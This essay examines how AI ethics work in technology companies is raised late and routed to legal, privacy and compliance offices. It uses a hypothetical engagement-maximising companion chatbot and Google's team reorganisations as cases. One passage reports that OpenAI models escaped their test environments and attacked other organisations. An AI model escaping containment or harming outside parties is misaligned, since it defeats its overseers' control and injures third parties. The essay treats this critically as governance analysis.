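# Ethics as an afterthought in technology companies: what happens when AI ethics is left to compliance teams

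## Ethical questions and compliance questions in an AI company

Technology companies use the term "AI ethics" for the work of finding out whom an AI product may harm and deciding what to do about it. Around 2018, they began to publish principles for this work and hire people to do it. Critics say that the work starts too late in a product's life, that it ends up with lawyers and compliance staff, and that this makes the products worse. Whether they are right depends partly on facts about companies, which are hard for outsiders to obtain. It also depends on the distinction between ethical questions and compliance questions, which people on both sides often blur.

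### Two kinds of question

An ethical question is about what a product should do to or for people, whether or not a law covers it. A compliance question is about whether a product, or the company's handling of it, meets a legal or regulatory duty. How a chatbot should respond to a user who mentions suicide is an ethical question. In California it is also a compliance question, because state law bars a company from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for such cases. Whether the company has counted its crisis referrals in time for an annual report is a compliance question and hardly an ethical one. Many ethical questions are not covered by any statute.

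People in the industry use "ethics" more loosely than this. In *Too Big a Word* (Data & Society, 2020), Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf found four meanings of the word in use: moral justice, corporate values, legal risk and compliance. Critics outside a company mostly mean moral justice, and ask, for instance, whether a gig-economy business is defensible at all. Moss and Metcalf thought the staff in charge of ethics were least equipped to take up such questions.

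Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues (2024) interviewed and surveyed managers between 2017 and 2019 for *Business Data Ethics*. These managers defined data ethics more narrowly, as how far a company goes beyond the legal minimum. By that definition, every new statute leaves less for ethics to cover. Under the wider definition, a question about self-harm is still an ethical question after a legislature passes a law on it, and a company can comply with the law and still answer the question badly.

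Those managers saw a lot of room beyond the minimum. A clear majority of survey respondents said the law either ignored the harms of advanced analytics or dealt with them unclearly. Even on discrimination, the best-covered harm, more than 40% called the law ambiguous. The survey probably over-represented companies that took the subject seriously, and it predates most law written for AI. By September 2026, there were at least twelve state laws on companion chatbots alone, which Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compare in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*.

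### A companion chatbot

A companion chatbot is software that maintains a human-like relationship with a user across conversations. Millions of people use them as friends, mentors or romantic partners, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

A hypothetical company sells a chatbot to adults. A clear notice tells users that it is an AI, and the company has a crisis protocol and breaks no law. The product team has tuned the model to maximise the time each user spends with it, because long sessions predict renewed subscriptions. This tuning has produced a behaviour that nobody designed. When a user types "goodnight", the chatbot replies with a new question, often about something the user was worried about earlier in the week.

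A compliance reviewer would work from the statutes. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, sets out the duties in California, Oregon and Washington side by side, and with those and the other state laws to hand the reviewer would ask:

- Could a reasonable person take the chatbot for a human? California requires a clear notice if so. Washington will require one in every case from January 2027, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours.
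- Does the company have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and can the public read it on the company's website?
- Can the company count its crisis referrals? California requires annual figures from July 2027.
- How does the company know that its users are adults? A second California statute, which Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, describe, makes operators either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Under the state's proposed rules a user's own word will not do.
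- Does the chatbot ever pass itself off as a therapist? Several states forbid that.

An ethics reviewer would look at the same product and ask:

- Are people who talk to it for three hours a day better off, and how would the company find out?
- Which users supply most of the minutes? If they are mostly isolated, bereaved or ill, the business rests on them.
- Is the question after "goodnight" persuasion or exploitation? Hirsch, in a separate essay, lists telling the two apart among the tasks that privacy law does not set.
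- A user who reads the notice learns that the chatbot is a machine. Would the same user be content to learn what the company tuned it to do?
- Should minutes be the target at all? The company could train on something else, such as whether users say a week later that they were glad of the conversation. What would that cost?
- What does the company owe someone who has come to depend on the chatbot when it withdraws the product?

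The compliance reviewer can close most items with a document or a test. Some of the ethics reviewer's items need research, and others need someone with authority to make a judgement that may cost the company money. No answer to these items would make the product unlawful, and the product is not malfunctioning. Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020) reports Moss's more general point, made at a Stanford seminar, that many of technology's most stubborn social effects come from products that "work exactly as intended."

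The ethics reviewer cannot assume that the harm is real, though. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at Berkeley, said in a California Senate press release that companies' techniques for raising engagement were creating dependency and even addiction in children and other vulnerable people. But she was speaking in support of a bill, and the Judiciary Committee's analysis, which cites many reports that the products are addictive, adds that those reports call for more research.

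For children, some ethical questions are already becoming compliance questions. Tobey and colleagues list limits on maximising engagement among the protections for minors in many of the twelve laws. New York went further in October 2026. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the state will prohibit a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 from January 2027, and that a violation can lead to damages or the shutdown of the chatbot. California's new statute will require a written risk assessment before release and protective defaults, including turning off the chatbot's long-term memory. How a chatbot replies to "goodnight" may therefore soon be a compliance question when the user is fifteen, while the same design remains only an ethical question when the user is forty.

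An early draft of SB 243, California's first companion-chatbot law, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from rewarding any user at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That clause would have made the imaginary company's central design choice a compliance question, but legislators dropped it. The law they passed in 2025 deals mainly with disclosure and self-harm.

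An ethical question like this may still become a compliance question under general consumer-protection law. Eight states sued OpenAI under such law in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults. Calling the conduct in the example "lawful" therefore assumes that no such claim would succeed, which a real compliance reviewer could not take for granted.

### Where a legal rule obstructs an ethical aim

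The two kinds of question can also conflict. A company that uses a model to score loan applications may want to know whether the model turns down creditworthy people from one ethnic group more often than others. To find out, the company needs to know which applicants belong to the group, but financial rules often restrict collecting and using that information. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies of practitioners, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) found such constraints in lending. They also found that limits on demographic data made it hard for companies to recruit testers from marginalised communities.

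Practitioners work around the gap with substitutes. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Some split their data by language, region or zip code. The team at one social media company gave up on using groups and tried to reduce differences between all individual users, hoping this would also reduce differences between groups.

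A substitute for ethnicity can make a gap in rejection rates look smaller than it is. Suppose the lender's model rejects 30% of creditworthy applicants from the group and 10% of all other creditworthy applicants, a gap of 20 points. The company cannot see ethnicity, so it compares two districts. The group makes up 70% of creditworthy applicants in one and 30% in the other. The districts' rejection rates for creditworthy applicants are therefore 24% (0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10) and 16% (0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10), a gap of only 8 points.

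Correcting the model may also conflict with the law. A simple correction is to treat the disadvantaged group differently, but Data & Society notes that purposely treating people differently by race might be illegal whatever the motive. The rules still make sense, because a lender that never learns an applicant's race has a harder time discriminating on purpose. The conflict is between two ethical aims, preventing deliberate discrimination and correcting bias in the model, and the legislature has written only the first into law. A compliance reviewer who refuses to allow data on race is therefore right about the law, but the bias goes unmeasured.

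### Stages and offices

An AI product passes through roughly six stages. Teams return to earlier stages, and a company that builds on another firm's model inherits data and training choices it often cannot inspect. The order still helps show where a question could come up.

| Stage | What people decide | In the companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | What the product is for and how to measure success | Company for lonely adults; success means minutes |
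| Data | Which records to train and test on | Past conversations, with the long ones marked as good |
| Training | Which behaviour to reward | Replies that keep the user typing |
| Evaluation | Which tests count and what score is enough | Tests for forbidden content, none for dependence |
| Launch review | Whether the product may ship, and with what changes | AI notice, crisis protocol, privacy terms |
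| After launch | What to monitor and when to step in | Complaints, crisis referrals, renewals |

Launch review is the set of checks a product must pass shortly before release. Ahlawat and colleagues found that companies with settled procedures had added a responsible AI review to their existing reviews for privacy, accessibility and security. The choice that troubles the chatbot's ethics reviewer belongs to the first row of the table, and training then builds it into the model.

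The product team, meaning the managers, engineers and designers who own the product, decides what ships. Several other offices have narrower jobs. Lawyers interpret statutes and defend the company against lawsuits. A privacy office looks after personal data. Some companies also have a separate compliance department that checks conduct against fixed rules. The difference between these offices matters to insiders. *Management Structures and Functions* (Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues, 2024) reports that one manager thought it made sense to move ethics from compliance to legal, partly to escape "checkbox" thinking. For most purposes, though, these offices all work to make sure the company meets its legal duties, so "compliance function" is a fair name for all of them.

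Public policy staff deal with legislators and regulators, and in some companies they help to write internal rules. Trust and safety staff handle abuse and harmful content, mostly on products already in use. The responsible AI team, whatever the company calls it, has to find and reduce the harms of AI products, but it usually owns no product itself. One person Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed recalled a team with its own managers, engineers and designers, "but we didn't have a product", so its members had to search the company for products to work on.

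### Principles and ethics staff since 2018

Deng and colleagues date most technology companies' active engagement with responsible AI to 2018. That year saw the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over political consultants' use of Facebook users' data, and the staff protests that led Google to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. According to Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), companies responded to the public "techlash" by publishing AI principles and hiring social scientists and engineers. The new staff had titles such as responsible AI lead or civil liberties lead, and at least one company put philosophers with doctorates on its privacy and ethics team. Such posts were still uncommon. In the 2017–2019 research by Hirsch and colleagues, almost 90% of survey respondents said their company had a chief privacy officer, but only 17% said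 it had a chief data ethics officer or similar.

The Stanford brief, based on 25 interviews, concluded that relatively few companies had changed their operations much to match their principles. Organisational researchers call this gap between policy and practice decoupling. In the review by Deng and colleagues, which covers publications up to August 2025, studies from 2023 onwards describe dedicated posts, in-house fairness tests and regular documentation, whereas earlier studies found lone enthusiasts improvising. But more than 120 of the 161 studies, including recent ones, mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft.

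### The charge as four claims

The critics' complaint contains four claims:

1. Ethical questions about AI products come late.
2. They go to the compliance function.
3. The compliance function narrows them.
4. The product is worse than it would otherwise have been.

A company may consider ethical questions too late, or it may reduce them to compliance questions, and either problem can occur without the other. A question might reach a lawyer only a week before launch and still be considered in full. Another could arrive in good time and still be reduced to a compliance question. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence.

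To check whether an ethical question came up too late, researchers can compare the date somebody first raised it with the date the design became expensive to change. The second claim, that ethical questions go to compliance teams, is the easiest to check because organisation charts, job descriptions and surveys can show where questions go. To check for narrowing, researchers can compare the question somebody raised with the question the reviewers answered. The extreme form of narrowing is symbolic compliance, where a company adopts the paperwork a law suggests but doesn't change its practice.

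The fourth claim compares the existing product with one that nobody built, so testing it requires a substitute, such as a similar product that had earlier review, a rejected design that survives in the company's records, or an experiment. Such evidence is scarce. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can establish what practitioners believe would have happened, but not what would have happened. "Worse" also has to mean worse for users, because a companion chatbot that lets people go to bed may be better for them but reduce the company's revenue.

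## How late ethical questions are raised

An ethical question is late if someone raises it after the company has made the choices that would answer it. At the imaginary companion-chatbot company, the question of whether minutes of use should be the target is late once the team has marked long conversations as good and trained the model on them, even if release is six months away. The team can wait until the week before launch to ask whether users can find the crisis protocol, because a web page is quick to change.

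A company can still act on a late question, but doing so is harder. Before anyone has labelled the data, a manager who hears the question about minutes only has to weigh one target against another. After training, the manager also has to decide whether the better target justifies relabelling, retraining, retesting and probably missing the launch date.

The earliest choices in a project tend to have the widest effects. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025), a guide for people who build generative AI systems, starts with problem formulation, when a team settles the intended use and has done little or no technical work. It warns that decisions at this stage affect the ethics of every later one. It also lists legal and compliance officers among the people who may take part, so they need not be brought in late.

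### Low priority and planned delay

Teams sometimes raise ethical questions early and still set them aside. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 software practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries. They found that fairness concerns arise early in development, often because the data leaves some groups out or the labels are poor, but that teams frequently give fairness lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features. An earlier ethics review would do little for such a team, because it already knows about the problem.

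OpenAI had a similar case in 2026. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026), a New York Times report, describes e-mails in which two employees warned top executives months before the company's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The warning concerned the security of testing and had little to do with product design, but executives received it early and put the release date first.

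Other delays are deliberate. Some of the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed described a "release and review" model, in which a company ships a product with some questions still open, watches how people use it and fixes problems as they appear. They accepted this because their teams were small, nobody could foresee every problem, and some wanted to see real use before imposing restrictions that might prove too cautious. One approved of an employer's plan to present a new product to the public as an experiment, because this left room for mistakes and made the release easier.

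Release-then-review can be orderly. A few participants negotiated a timetable with product teams that spread mitigations over several releases, so the company did not have to fix everything before the first. But a company can also claim afterwards that it had planned to review a question later, when nobody had thought of it. A fair test is whether somebody wrote the question down before release and settled who would look at which evidence, and when. If the chatbot company ships with a plan to survey its heaviest users after three months, and gives someone the power to change the training target, it has postponed the question, whereas merely reading complaints as they arrive would mean raising it late. In both cases, the first users are exposed to any harm before the company learns of it.

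### The trend in published studies

The broadest evidence on timing is the August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, which covers 161 peer-reviewed studies. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations in both directions. All nine authors had published work that qualified for the review, so it gives an insider's view of the field.

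The studies mostly record what practitioners say. Interviews were by far the most common method, and interview studies averaged 27 participants. Of the 161 studies, 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work. About 80% included participants from the United States, while nine included anyone from Asia. When such studies report that a team thought about bias early, they are nearly always relying on someone's memory, and that person often has a stake in how the team looks.

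In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness. Those who had usually did so because of a public incident or because one employee had pushed for it. Teams often neglected fairness when they first designed a feature and acted only when outsiders reported bias. Some developers came across a bias "by happenstance". In one study, practitioners said their companies had told them to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" and not to look for harmful biases.

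Deng and colleagues cite five studies from 2024 and 2025 in which many teams, while still framing the problem, check their training data and sensitive attributes for bias and ask which communities the product might disadvantage. An earlier study had found that teams often neglected fairness at that stage.

The direction of this change is believable because it fits the review's other findings for the same years, when companies created more specialist posts and their staff used fairness tools more. Its size is unknown because five studies are a small part of 161, and they cover different people and companies from the earlier ones. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. But a team can take an ethical question seriously and still raise it late.

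The shift also concerns bias in particular. A team can look for bias in a dataset before any model exists, by counting who appears in it and how the labels are distributed, but it can't measure future dependence on a companion chatbot that way. The review also contains contrary evidence. Companies now consult users more than they did, but typically after settling the core features, so users mostly help to find faults in an existing design. Responsible AI tools focus on a model's outputs and give little help with problem formulation or data.

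In their recommendations, Deng and colleagues warn that responsible AI work can fail because companies do it only just before deployment, or afterwards. They want it built into product reviews, model evaluation and other routine development work. Their warning is based on their reading of a large literature and includes no figures, so it supports the claim that lateness is a recognised problem but does not show how many products it affects.

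### Timing inside eight companies

The best source of detail is still the 2024 study by Ahlawat and colleagues. Between February and July 2023, when several of the companies were rushing to put generative AI into products, they interviewed 26 US-based practitioners who worked on AI ethics. Most were engineers, product or project managers, and researchers. The lead author found them through LinkedIn, personal contacts and referrals. The researchers did not set out to interview legal or policy staff, or product teams with no ethics role, so the people accused of coming late had no chance to reply.

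An applied scientist on an ethics team recalled joining the work on a major launch and being told that the product would ship in three months: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

The remark is weaker evidence of lateness than it first appears, because three months is enough time for a good deal of testing and some repairs. The scientist had no way to make the release depend on the results, and would still have had none if the company had issued the same instruction a year before shipping.

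Another participant said that in "the vast majority of cases", product teams thought about responsible AI only when development was nearly over. This person had adapted by concentrating on mitigations that a team can still apply at that point and spending less time recommending bigger ones, such as collecting new data. That is a sensible use of time, but it makes lateness harder to detect later, because a reviewer who has stopped asking for new data leaves no record of a request that came too late.

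Reviewers can also be late because nobody tells them the schedule. A manager in a machine-learning group said that the team tried to keep track of product teams' shipping dates but that product teams sometimes kept them secret. Ethics teams also want to plan much further ahead than product teams, which work to goals of between two weeks and three months. Ahlawat and colleagues note that work that does not fit the shorter cycle is likely to be deprioritized repeatedly.

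The three-month deadline, the remark about product teams' habits and the secret dates each come from a single participant. Even "the vast majority of cases" is one person's impression, not a count of products. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), which draws on other interviews from the period, similarly reports that product teams sometimes called in ethics staff too close to launch, although some companies required an impact assessment at the idea stage. It is therefore safe to say that late consultation was a familiar experience at large technology companies in about 2023, but these interviews don't show how common it was.

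A company that checks for ethical problems at the end of development may have first considered them earlier, so the date of its final review can be misleading. Ahlawat and colleagues found that at companies with a settled release process, product teams expected the responsible AI review and so had to think about potential harms beforehand. Several of these companies had more than one checkpoint, and product teams had to submit documents again when they launched a version to a different audience.

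### Surveys, start-ups and frontier laboratories

A good survey would record, for many product teams, when somebody first raised an ethical question and what the team had already decided by then. The surveys of 2025 and 2026 only come near this. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) has the most relevant question, about how often ethics comes up in each phase of development. All nine respondents said it came up at least sometimes during design, and three said most of the time or always. Two said it never came up during training. With so few respondents, these answers are weak evidence about the industry.

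Larger surveys cover the AI tools that companies use themselves. Above the Law's *In-House Counsel Report Companies Are Doing AI All Wrong* (2026) describes a poll by Paragon Legal in which some company lawyers said they are asked to assess an AI tool's risks only after deployment. In the same poll, 35% said AI use at their organisation was outpacing internal controls. These tools may be quite unlike the products a technology company builds and sells.

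The *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, is more encouraging. It found that 77% of surveyed organisations were working on AI governance, including 30% of those not yet using AI, and suggests that some may be setting up governance before they adopt AI. But product teams in these organisations may still wait until a week before launch to raise ethical questions.

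Outside guidance does little to encourage companies to start sooner. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026) examined trust marks and similar frameworks and found that most of their requirements apply once a model exists, during testing, validation and deployment, with less attention to planning and design. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which used a language model to sort governance documents by stage, found that they mention risks most often at deployment and in operation, and calls this a "post-hoc framing" of AI risks. Both findings are about documents, and companies may do more than the documents require. But a team that followed only this guidance could reach testing before encountering many of its requirements.

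There is little evidence on when start-ups raise ethical questions. Several studies in the review by Deng and colleagues found that start-ups have more trouble than large companies in securing support for responsible AI work. In one of these studies, from 2021, people at small firms saw the value of testing their models for bias, but the pressure to keep the business alive kept them from doing much of it. Start-ups may therefore raise ethical questions late or never.

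There is even less research on the frontier laboratories, which build the most capable models. Deng and colleagues found that, apart from some work published in 2025, most studies looked at older kinds of machine learning. They recommend that future research examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. For now, most of the evidence about when these companies raise ethical questions comes from their own published commitments and from press reports.

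A frontier safety framework sets out a developer's commitments on how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades these documents, partly on how often the developer promises to test during development. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promises to evaluate its models throughout their life and to report internally on the most advanced ones at least every six months. G42 got half marks for frequency because a fixed interval doesn't reflect how much computing has gone into a model since the previous test.

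Regular testing during development happens earlier than launch review, but the tests check whether a model has dangerous capabilities. They would not lead anyone to ask whether a companion chatbot should be designed to increase the time people spend using it. The commitments are also promises, and the marks are based on what a document contains, not on what the company did when a model was due for release.

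Press reports give a mixed picture of OpenAI. The warning that came months ahead had no effect, but in September 2026, the month that story appeared, the company dropped the planned release of another model over safety concerns, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Whether the questions could have come earlier

Product teams have a serious argument for raising ethical questions late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can tell what its effects will be, and by the time the effects are plain, the technology is entrenched and changing it is slow and expensive. If that is right, an ethics reviewer at the idea stage can do little more than guess, and a product team has good reason to wait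 for evidence. For example, a reviewer who had only a description of the chatbot would probably not have predicted that it would answer "goodnight" with another question.

Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation cite Collingridge far more than they engage with the work. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that stay easy to correct, because people will make mistakes about them, and did not conclude that companies should simply wait. For the chatbot company, this would mean keeping the means to retrain on a different target and not promising investors ever-longer sessions. By the same reasoning, releasing first and reviewing later is reasonable only while the company can still change what it has released at a price it would actually pay.

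Some harms are also easier to forecast than the dilemma implies. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that developers should do most of their risk work before the final training run. They can use scaling laws, which relate the computing put into a model to its performance, to estimate which danger thresholds the model is likely to cross, and prepare mitigations in advance. The paper recommends starting early because strong containment takes a long time to build and because staff who work well ahead of deployment are under less pressure to compromise to meet a release date. This is a proposal, and it covers capabilities that developers can measure, not harms such as loneliness and dependence, which have no scaling law.

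Other questions don't require a forecast. One is whether a product for lonely adults should aim for as many minutes of use as possible. This question concerns the company's purpose, so someone could ask it at the first meeting without knowing anything about "goodnight". The team might be unsure of the answer and might still go ahead, but it would at least have chosen the target itself before the training data determined it.

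The most direct reply to the defence comes from inside the companies. Two participants working on generative AI at different companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that their companies already knew about certain problems that dominated the news after a release, but had not made fixing them a priority. For those problems, at least, the companies did not lack foresight. The researchers do not name the products, so nobody can check the claim against a public record. Hindsight probably also makes the problems that reached the newspapers look more obvious than they were, since a list of known issues before a big launch may be long and most of them may never trouble anybody.

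This evidence also weakens part of the critics' case. If staff knew of the problems before release, then somebody had raised the question by then, and the company chose to ship. The interviews don't establish whether staff discovered the problems before or after making the design choices behind them. The critics are right that the question was late if the discovery came after those choices, but if it came before, the company had its answer in time and failed to act on it.

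## How ethics work reaches legal, privacy, policy and compliance offices

Who handles an ethical question depends on how the company divides up its work, and ethics work reaches lawyers, privacy managers and compliance staff by several routes. Employees take a new question to the office that handled a similar one before. Ethics staff add their checks to a privacy or security review that product teams already have to pass. Executives move an existing ethics team to another division when they reorganise. In 2025, Meta also planned to have software do most of its product risk reviews, which would take those reviews away from staff even if no team moved.

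### Questions that go to the privacy office

Ethics work most often reaches these offices with hardly any decision by the company. In interviews from 2017 to 2019, Hirsch and colleagues found that most of the companies had made a chief privacy officer, or some other privacy manager, responsible for data ethics. One of these managers said, "We've become the de facto ethics team", because colleagues came with "far more than just privacy questions". The researchers concluded that this had happened more by default than by design.

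Companies had long seen loss of privacy as the main harm from personal data, so employees who were worried about data went to the privacy office. When companies began using the same data for prediction and persuasion, employees took their worries about bias and manipulation there too. At the imaginary chatbot company, an engineer might be uneasy that the chatbot answers "goodnight" by bringing up something the user was anxious about on Tuesday. The reply draws on stored conversations, so the engineer asks the privacy manager, who can say whether the company is allowed to keep them and use them this way. Privacy law probably won't settle whether the company should use them to keep an anxious person awake, so the manager has to decide whether to take on that question too.

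Some managers take on such questions. The one with the "de facto ethics team" employed philosophers to help the team think about whether the company should offer encrypted communications that no government could read. Another recalled a chief executive saying "I want compliance out of your title", because the job was about customer trust. A third had added data ethics to the department's name because much of what the company did with data was in areas that no law covered. These managers were describing their own departments, and they all worked at companies with a significant commitment to data ethics. Their accounts are good evidence that a privacy office can take on ethical questions, but not that most do.

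The legal or compliance office was the other common choice. One interviewee pointed out that the legal department already did due diligence on data use throughout the company, so it had contacts everywhere and could spot ethical problems wherever they came up. This is a good reason to raise ethical questions with lawyers first, though it does less to justify letting them decide the answers.

Some companies shared the decision by setting up data ethics committees. These usually included people from legal, privacy, security, communications, data analytics and engineering, along with the business unit whose project was under review. In the researchers' 2019 survey, 33% of respondents said their company used such a committee for formal reviews, while more than 40% said their company had only an informal process or none.

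### Surveys of who is responsible

At most companies in the same survey, the privacy office or the legal department had primary responsibility for managing the ethical risks of big data analytics. More than half of the individuals in charge had a background in law or compliance. This strongly supports the critics' second claim, that ethical questions go to the compliance function. But the survey covered businesses that used advanced analytics, not only technology companies, and it came before generative AI.

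More recent figures are harder to interpret. *The rise (or not) of AI ethics officers*, a 2025 Computer Weekly feature, cites a survey for the software company Dastra in which 51% of organisations saw AI compliance as a matter for the data protection officer, the person who oversees a company's handling of personal data under European law. The article gives neither the sample size nor the question's wording. The figure is also about AI compliance, so a respondent might expect the data protection officer to handle the paperwork for the EU's AI Act and still think that a product manager should decide how a chatbot responds to lonely people.

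The people quoted in the feature disagree about whether the data protection officer is a good choice. Jérôme de Mercey, a co-founder of Dastra who has a commercial interest in the answer, argues that these officers are used to assessing risks to people because European data protection law is based on fundamental rights. Brandon Purcell, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, replies that they are unlikely to know enough about AI. When a company buys a pre-trained model, the officer may not know what to ask about where the data came from or how the developer evaluated the model. Purcell says the person who leads responsible AI typically sits with the chief data officer, if there is one, or with the chief information officer.

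Smaller businesses may hardly face the choice. Isabella Grandi of the consultancy NTT Data says that in most places ethical oversight is added to somebody's existing job, often in data governance or legal, and carries limited influence. This is one consultant's impression, but it fits what the privacy managers described several years earlier.

Job titles also make it hard to tell who handles ethics. Purcell says companies tend to avoid the word "ethics", which can be contentious when customers and staff come from many cultures, and that most look for people to do "AI governance" instead. That term can cover an inventory of AI tools, a security check on a supplier or a decision about whom a product may harm. A company can therefore truthfully say in a survey that its legal department is responsible for AI governance even if its engineers make most of the ethical decisions, or the reverse.

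### Ethics checks added to other reviews

Ethics staff sometimes choose the compliance route because it gives them access to products. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (Dave, 2024) reported that in early 2024 every Google project had to undergo a privacy review, while most teams could decide whether to seek guidance on the company's AI principles. The ethics reviewers, a group of about 30 people, had completed more than 500 reviews in the previous year, but a product team that saw no ethical problem in its own project could generally skip the ethics review.

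Some of the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied solved this problem by adding ethics questions to a compulsory review. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues had described the tactic in a 2023 study based on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners at 17 companies. Where fairness work had few resources and little reward, practitioners "piggybacked" on existing requirements such as privacy assessments, though they worried that doing so might compromise the work.

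Product teams at the chatbot company already fill out a privacy form on what data a feature uses, how long the company keeps it and who can see it. With little extra work, the ethics staff could add two questions to the form, on whom the feature might harm and what the team has done about it. Every team would then have to answer them before shipping, and a poor answer could delay the release if the company gave the ethics answers the same force as the privacy answers.

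The added questions are also subject to the form's limits. A product team probably fills in the form once it knows which data the feature will use, and by then the team may have chosen its measure of success. The event that triggers the review may also be the wrong one. If the company retrains the chatbot to lengthen conversations, using records it already holds for training, the change may involve no new personal data and so no new privacy review. The ethics staff would then miss the design change that matters most to them, even though their questions are part of a compulsory review.

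### Google's reorganisations

Google created its Responsible Innovation team in 2018, after the protests over Project Maven, to review projects against the company's new AI principles. The team gave advice and sometimes blocked projects. According to Dave, it stopped the release of image generators and voice-synthesis algorithms that people could have used to make deepfakes. Google has since moved this team and other responsibility staff several times.

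| Date | Staff | New home | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation team | Office of Compliance and Integrity, within global affairs | More centralised governance across products |
| January 2024 | About 90% of the same team | Trust and safety, also within global affairs | Closer ties to established product reviews |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory | Closer to where models are built |
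| September 2026 | DeepMind's responsibility unit, about 90 people | Global affairs | Responsibility teams closer together |

Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) called the move into the compliance office a "milestone moment" that reflected the growing maturity of the company's governance. Some members of the team feared that their work would focus more on protecting Google and less on preventing harm to consumers.

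The team's later record suggests that it kept raising ethical questions after the change. While it was in the compliance office, it reviewed Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Google says the team prompted a decision to limit Bard's use of personal pronouns, so that users would be less inclined to treat the chatbot as human. The decision dealt with much the same questions that the ethics reviewer would ask about the companion chatbot. But it is a single decision, reported by the company itself, and does not show whether the team dropped other questions that it would have pursued before 2022.

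The team did not, however, handle ethical review of Google's most advanced models, including Gemini. A separate Responsibility and Safety Council inside DeepMind did that. Google moved its research teams into DeepMind in April 2024. One reason, according to Google's *Building for our AI future*, was that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled." Google thus placed these staff with engineering rather than compliance, although it had recently moved other responsibility teams into trust and safety.

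In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move DeepMind's responsibility unit to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The Journal's reporter had seen the internal e-mail announcing the change, according to a newsletter summary, Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The unit tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and leave them knowing less about what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that staff feared becoming less able to identify cybersecurity threats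 in new models.

Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. That may be true even if the staff are right that they will lose contact with the people who build Gemini. In 2024, Google had treated closeness to the models as a reason to move people in the other direction. The staff objected before the move took effect, so their objections are predictions. A later study could test them by comparing, before and after September 2026, how long before release the unit gets access to a new model and how much it publishes.

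Like Google, Microsoft and Meta rearranged their ethics work. In March 2023, Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team, which had worked with product designers, but kept a central Office of Responsible AI to set rules. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in 2022 and broke up its Responsible AI team in late 2023, moving most of that team's members to generative AI.

### Policy offices and compliance offices

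Policy and compliance offices have different jobs, even when they are in the same division, as they were at Google. A compliance officer checks whether the company meets duties that somebody else has written, while part of a policy officer's job is to persuade the people who write them. Critics nevertheless often treat a transfer to a policy office as a transfer to compliance.

The difference could matter for research like the DeepMind unit's work on psychological effects. Suppose a company's own study finds that people who talk to its chatbot for three hours a day become lonelier. A compliance officer would check whether the finding creates a duty, such as revising a risk assessment, and would want it properly recorded because a regulator might later ask for the record. A policy officer arguing against a bill on chatbot design would notice that the bill's supporters could quote the study.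 Even an honest officer could prefer a more cautious summary, or publication after the vote.

One advantage of a policy office is that its staff often hear what worries legislators long before there is a statute, so they can warn a product team about a harm that no law covers yet. For example, a policy officer who had followed the early drafts of California's chatbot law would know that legislators had considered restricting rewards for long sessions, while a compliance officer working only from existing duties might have nothing to say about the practice. An ethics team in a policy office is therefore at less risk from a narrow view of the law than from the office's concern with how the team's answers will look.

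One person may be responsible for legal, policy and safety work. Stanford University's profile *Tom Lue* describes a vice-president at Google DeepMind who oversees the legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance teams, and who was previously its general counsel. Safety staff inside an AI laboratory may therefore still report to a lawyer.

### OpenAI's head of ethics

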